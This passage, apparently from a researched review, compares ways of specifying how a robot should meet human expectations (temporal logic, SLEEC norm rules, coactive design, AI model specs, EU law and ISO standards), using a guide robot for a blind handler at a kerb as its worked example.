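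There is also a true model of the task, M\*, which neither the robot nor the handler has. At the kerb, M\*<sub>r</sub> contains a car and M<sup>H</sup><sub>r</sub> contains a clear road. Keeping these separate prevents the robot from assuming that the handler knows about the car just because the robot does. Including M\* also allows for the possibility that the robot's cameras may be wrong.

Zahedi and colleagues sort behaviour into communicating a model and following one. Telling the handler about the car is communication, because it changes her beliefs about the road and about why the robot stopped. Keeping to her destination is following a model, because the robot acts on its estimate of what she wants. The framework shows which models a designer has to compare, but it doesn't determine when to speak or whose model to trust. Zahedi and colleagues also found that the work they reviewed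 on correcting a person's model of the task implicitly assumed that the machine had estimated that model correctly.

### Temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic, so a formula can describe behaviour over time. One way to write the crossing rule is:

- G(car coming → not step out)
- G(stop → F explain)
- G(destination changes → handler agreed)
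- F(arrive)

The fourth formula is essential because a robot that stayed at the kerb for ever and explained itself would satisfy the first three. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a self-driving car joining a motorway, where the safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near. The second formula is too weak, because an explanation given an hour later would satisfy it. To require an explanation within two seconds, designers need a version of the logic that includes time limits.

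Engineers can use such formulas in several ways. Synthesis automatically generates a controller from them. Verification explores every behaviour of a model of the system and either confirms that the formulas hold or produces a counterexample. Monitoring checks the formulas while the robot runs and can switch it to a safe mode. Testing can handle far more realistic situations but provides no guarantees. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend combining these methods because none is reliable enough alone.

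A guarantee covers only what the specification states, and only while its assumptions hold. Nobody can prove that the robot will arrive if the traffic might never stop, so the proof has to assume the road clears from time to time. It probably also has to assume the handler keeps hold of the harness. If she lets go and steps out, the guarantee no longer applies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people become less cautious as they get used to a machine, so an assumption that is true in her first week may be false after six months.

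In *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019) included a person in the specification for a robot that delivers and collects work. They used a model of the worker's workload to generate a controller that would raise productivity without causing a stressful backlog. The guarantee is only as reliable as the workload model. Similarly, a formula can require the robot to explain a stop, but "explain" will usually mean that the robot played a message, not that the handler understood it.

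### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules are meant to be readable by lawyers, ethicists and users as well as engineers. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. As Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, explain, a rule names a trigger, a response and often a deadline, followed by exceptions that begin with "unless". The crossing rule might become:

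- **when** ForwardCommand **then** StepOut **unless** carComing **then** StayAtKerb
- **when** StayAtKerb **then** SayWhy **within** 2 seconds
- **when** RouteBlocked **then** SuggestRouteToDestination **within** 1 minute

The deadline for an explanation has to suit the situation. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system has two minutes to explain a change in its behaviour, which would be far too long for someone waiting at a kerb.

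The order of the exceptions also matters, because the last one that applies takes precedence. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. A further exception makes it open them if the user is highly distressed. That seems humane for curtains, but the same exception at the end of the crossing rule could kill someone, because a handler's distress would override the refusal to cross in front of a car.

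Software can find conflicts between rules before anyone builds the robot. Suppose a mobility trainer adds a rule that the robot must not speak for ten seconds after reaching a kerb, so that the handler can listen to the traffic. If the handler says "forward" after three seconds and a car is coming, the robot has to explain within two seconds why it isn't moving, but it also has to stay silent for another seven. Designers could resolve this by replacing the spoken explanation with an agreed signal through the harness.

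Calinescu and colleagues describe a similar conflict in rules for a home-care robot. One rule requires it to call for emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call if someone is lying on the floor, but forbids it for four minutes if that person doesn't agree. If the alarm sounds a minute after someone falls and refuses help, the robot can't obey both rules. The check also showed that an unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the second rule would make the robot wait four minutes before calling for support for the people who most need it.

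Their repair lifts the ban for unresponsive people and shortens it to one minute for everyone else. This removes the conflict, but the rule now protects a conscious person's refusal for only a minute. An explicit exception for the smoke alarm would have avoided that. A checker can show that two rules conflict, but people still have to decide which should take priority.

Such problems are common. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), teams including ethicists, lawyers and engineers checked 233 rules from nine case studies and found 62 issues. Besides conflicts, these included redundant rules, rules too weak to prevent harm, and rules so strict that the system couldn't do its job. Fixing these issues takes some skill. SLEEC rules are close to ordinary English, but *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding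 of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that people without technical training struggle to interpret the counterexamples that one checker produces.

Engineers can also check a robot's design against the rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, one design made the care robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker found a sequence of events in which someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help too late. A guide robot that finished announcing a street name before stopping would have the same fault.

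The best evidence that a running system can follow SLEEC rules comes from De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes through rehabilitation, and built software that monitors the situation and makes the robot do what the rules require. The software selected the correct response in all 750 test cases, taking 76 milliseconds on average. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover about 11 centimetres in that time.

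That delay seems acceptable at a kerb. But the researchers supplied the conditions directly, so the software never had to work out from a camera whether a patient was exercising or in pain. The perfect score shows that it applied the rules correctly to the facts it received. A guide robot that applied its rules correctly would still lead its handler into the path of a car if it failed to detect the car.

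### Requirements from who depends on whom

Coactive design starts from how people and machines rely on each other. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that engineers have concentrated on what a machine can do alone and what it may do without permission, and have neglected its ability to support joint work. The paper distinguishes hard dependencies, without which a task can't proceed, from soft ones, which help but aren't essential. If one party depends on another, somebody also has to monitor the situation or wait for a signal.

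Applied to the crossing, this gives a list of requirements:

| Dependency | Kind | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot needs to know her destination | Hard | A way for her to state it and change it |
| She needs protection from cars she can't hear | Hard | Sensors that detect them, and the ability to stop |
| She could use the reason for the stop | Soft | A message she can take in on a noisy street |
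| The robot could use what she hears | Soft | A way for her to tell it, and for it to use the information |
| She needs to know when the danger has passed | Monitoring | A signal that the robot is ready to go |

This approach draws attention to requirements that a rule about the robot alone would miss. The original crossing rule doesn't mention what the handler can hear, although she may hear a motorcycle before the cameras detect it. Each requirement also involves both the robot and the handler, since a warning is useless if she can't perceive it.

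The word "soft" could mislead designers, though, by making the explanation look optional. If the system stops without explaining why, the handler may step out alone.

Johnson and colleagues support their approach with a pilot study of 12 people, who worked in teams of two to eight to find coloured blocks in virtual rooms and deliver them in order. About 60% of their communication consisted of updates on their progress and what they had seen, much of which wasn't strictly necessary. This suggests that people rely heavily on soft dependencies. However, the teams included no machines, and the researchers say the results are too early to be conclusive.

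### Prose

Companies that build general-purpose assistants can't list every trigger and response in advance, so they mostly write in prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists largely of instructions addressed to the model. In the same style, the crossing rule might read:

> Never lead the handler into the path of a vehicle, even if she insists. If you stop, tell her why in a few words, unless she has asked for a different signal. She chooses the destination. If the way is blocked, suggest another way to get there.

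OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks such instructions. Hard rules bind the model whatever users or developers say, while defaults apply until someone changes them. The sentence about vehicles would be a hard rule, and the one about explanations would be a default. For unclear cases, the Model Spec lists considerations to weigh, such as whether an action is reversible, and gives examples of good and bad responses.

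According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a September 2025 update to the document added that agents should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. An August 2026 update clarified how a model should deal with false premises. The command "forward" rests on a false premise if the handler wrongly believes the road is clear.

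The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on the model's judgement. It has a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains the reasons behind its guidance. To be helpful, Claude should consider a person's immediate wants, deeper goals and unstated standards, and respect their right to make their own decisions. This is close to the distinction between commands, intents and constraints. A guide robot with such a document could reason about unforeseen cases, such as a flooded crossing, but its makers would find its behaviour harder to predict.

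OpenAI argues that even a highly intelligent model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values, and because people can't debate a boundary that nobody has written down. This is a convincing case for a public document, but it doesn't show that models will follow one.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested compliance with the Model Spec using 596 short conversations that covered all the parts concerning text. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The grader was also GPT-5 Thinking, which may have favoured its own answers. The conversations were mostly simple and everyday, and none tested agents taking actions, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would control a robot.

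Matters of style and safety also count equally in the percentages, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. A robot that obeyed its crossing rule 89% of the time would fail at about one dangerous crossing in nine.

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies and found similar levels of adherence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Newer models have replaced both. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and what they do to ensure it. This seems a reasonable minimum, because people may rely on a published rule that the model doesn't reliably follow.

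### Law and standards

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, contains a clause close to the second part of the crossing rule. The clause covers machinery that operates with varying levels of autonomy and is intended to change its own behaviour or logic. Where relevant, such machinery must respond to people appropriately and tell operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. The regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 manufacturers still follow the older Machinery Directive. A guide robot whose software never changes after sale might fall outside the clause, even though its handler would need explanations just as much.

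The EU's AI Act requires that people who supervise a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Whether this covers a particular guide robot depends on how the law classifies the robot. The original 2024 text set start dates of August 2026 and August 2027 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so manufacturers can't rely on those dates. The override requirement is also hard to reconcile with a robot that should sometimes refuse commands. A blind handler who doesn't know a car is coming could override the robot's refusal without the understanding that the Act also requires.

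ISO 10218:2025 is an international safety standard for industrial robots and the workplaces that use them. It covers hazards that engineers can measure, such as the force of a robot arm that touches a worker, but includes little about whether the worker understands what the robot is about to do. It excludes robots that provide personal services or aid people with disabilities, so it wouldn't apply to a guide robot. Like other standards of this kind, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

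The formats leave different things to judgement:

| Format | What someone can check | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Whether another plan would score better | The size of each cost and penalty |
| Temporal logic | Whether any behaviour in the model breaks a formula | Whether the model of the street and the person is accurate |
| SLEEC rules | Whether rules conflict, and whether a design obeys them | Which exceptions to include, and in what order |
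| Coactive design | Whether each dependency has matching abilities on both sides | Which dependencies matter |
| Prose | How a system behaves in a sample of cases | What the words mean in a new case |
| Law | Whether the maker has the required features and documents | What counts as "appropriate" or "comprehensible" |

A guide robot's makers will probably need several kinds of specification. They could begin with the legal duty to explain, turn it into a SLEEC rule with a deadline, and verify the part of the design that controls stopping. Prose would be better for specifying how the robot talks to its handler about her options, where an odd choice of words does little harm.

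### Whose expectations, and which kind

None of these formats determines whose expectations the robot should meet. Suppose the handler wants to cross a main road, but her brother configured the robot to avoid main roads. OpenAI's order of authority places developers above users, so if the brother counts as a developer, his instruction prevails. That is arguably the wrong result when the handler is an adult who understands the risk.

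Calinescu and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such questions during design. If those people can't agree, the project would be cancelled, which the researchers describe as a positive outcome because it prevents a harmful system. But cancellation also leaves a blind woman without a robot because other people disagreed about her. A better default is to let her choose her destination and the risks she knowingly takes, but not let her order the robot to do things that endanger others.

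Experts who agree on a rule may disagree about what it protects. De Sanctis and colleagues had a rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. Two of the experts they consulted thought it protected the patient's autonomy, a third saw it as a legal requirement, and a fourth pointed out that the principles might apply to the patient, the person asking for the data, or both. The researchers then began recording which person each principle was meant to protect. Guide-robot designers could usefully do the same, since a rule about stopping protects drivers as well as the handler.

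Designers also have to choose whether a robot should match what people predict it will do, as explicable planning usually tries to, or what people think it ought to do. Leahy and Siu would let a robot keep an efficient search pattern that looks aimless to an observer, as long as its makers warn the user. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that a robot has to look safe as well as be safe, so it may need a larger margin than physical safety requires.

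These positions are compatible if each kind of expectation is used for a different decision. The robot can choose its action based on what the handler thinks it should do, and decide whether to explain based on what she predicts it will do. At the kerb, the robot stops because she wouldn't want to be hit, and tells her why because she expected it to walk.

### Updating and correcting the model

A robot's model of its handler will go out of date. Kress-Gazit and colleagues distinguish changes over a day, such as tiredness, from changes over months, such as declining strength. They also warn that people may give a machine less input as they come to trust it. A robot could mistake this drop in input for approval of everything it does.

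De Sanctis and colleagues let designers add or remove rules while a system is in use. Calinescu and colleagues also want robots to adapt to individuals, but note that keeping formal guarantees while a system adapts is an unsolved problem. One compromise would be to let the robot update its settings for her walking speed and preferred routes by itself, but require a person to approve and recheck any change to when it stops for cars. Otherwise the robot might gradually learn from a year of safe crossings to accept smaller gaps in the traffic.

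The handler also needs a way to correct the robot. HATP's designers planned to show people a simplified version of the plan and let them change part of it. Bob, for example, could say that he will get the glass himself. When a robot refuses a command on safety grounds, Slavkovik and colleagues also ask for a justification backed by a safety analysis. At a kerb the robot has time to say only "car", but the handler should be able to ask for the details later.

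She should be able to correct only some of the robot's beliefs. If it wrongly believes that she wants the café, it should accept her correction. If she says that the road is clear, the robot should treat that as her belief and keep the car on its own map. An interface could let her edit facts about herself but only report suspected errors in facts about the street. It would also have to work by speech or touch, since she may not be able to use a settings page on a screen.

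### Testing a specification with the people it affects

The developers of these formats have mostly tested whether a system matches its specification, and much less often whether the specification suits the people it is for. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four experts, all computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, to review their rehabilitation rules. The experts improved the rules, but a patient or a nurse might have raised different objections. The designers of the home-care robot in Calinescu and colleagues' example did better by defining its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

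Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that researchers also need a definition of social failure, because standing too close to someone and dropping an object they are carrying with the robot differ in seriousness. For the crossing rule, researchers could record how often the robot led a handler into danger and how often it stopped without good reason. After each stop, they could ask the handler why she thought the robot had stopped and what she would have done if it had stayed silent. At the end of the walk, they should check whether she reached the place she wanted to go, which might not be the destination stored in the robot.
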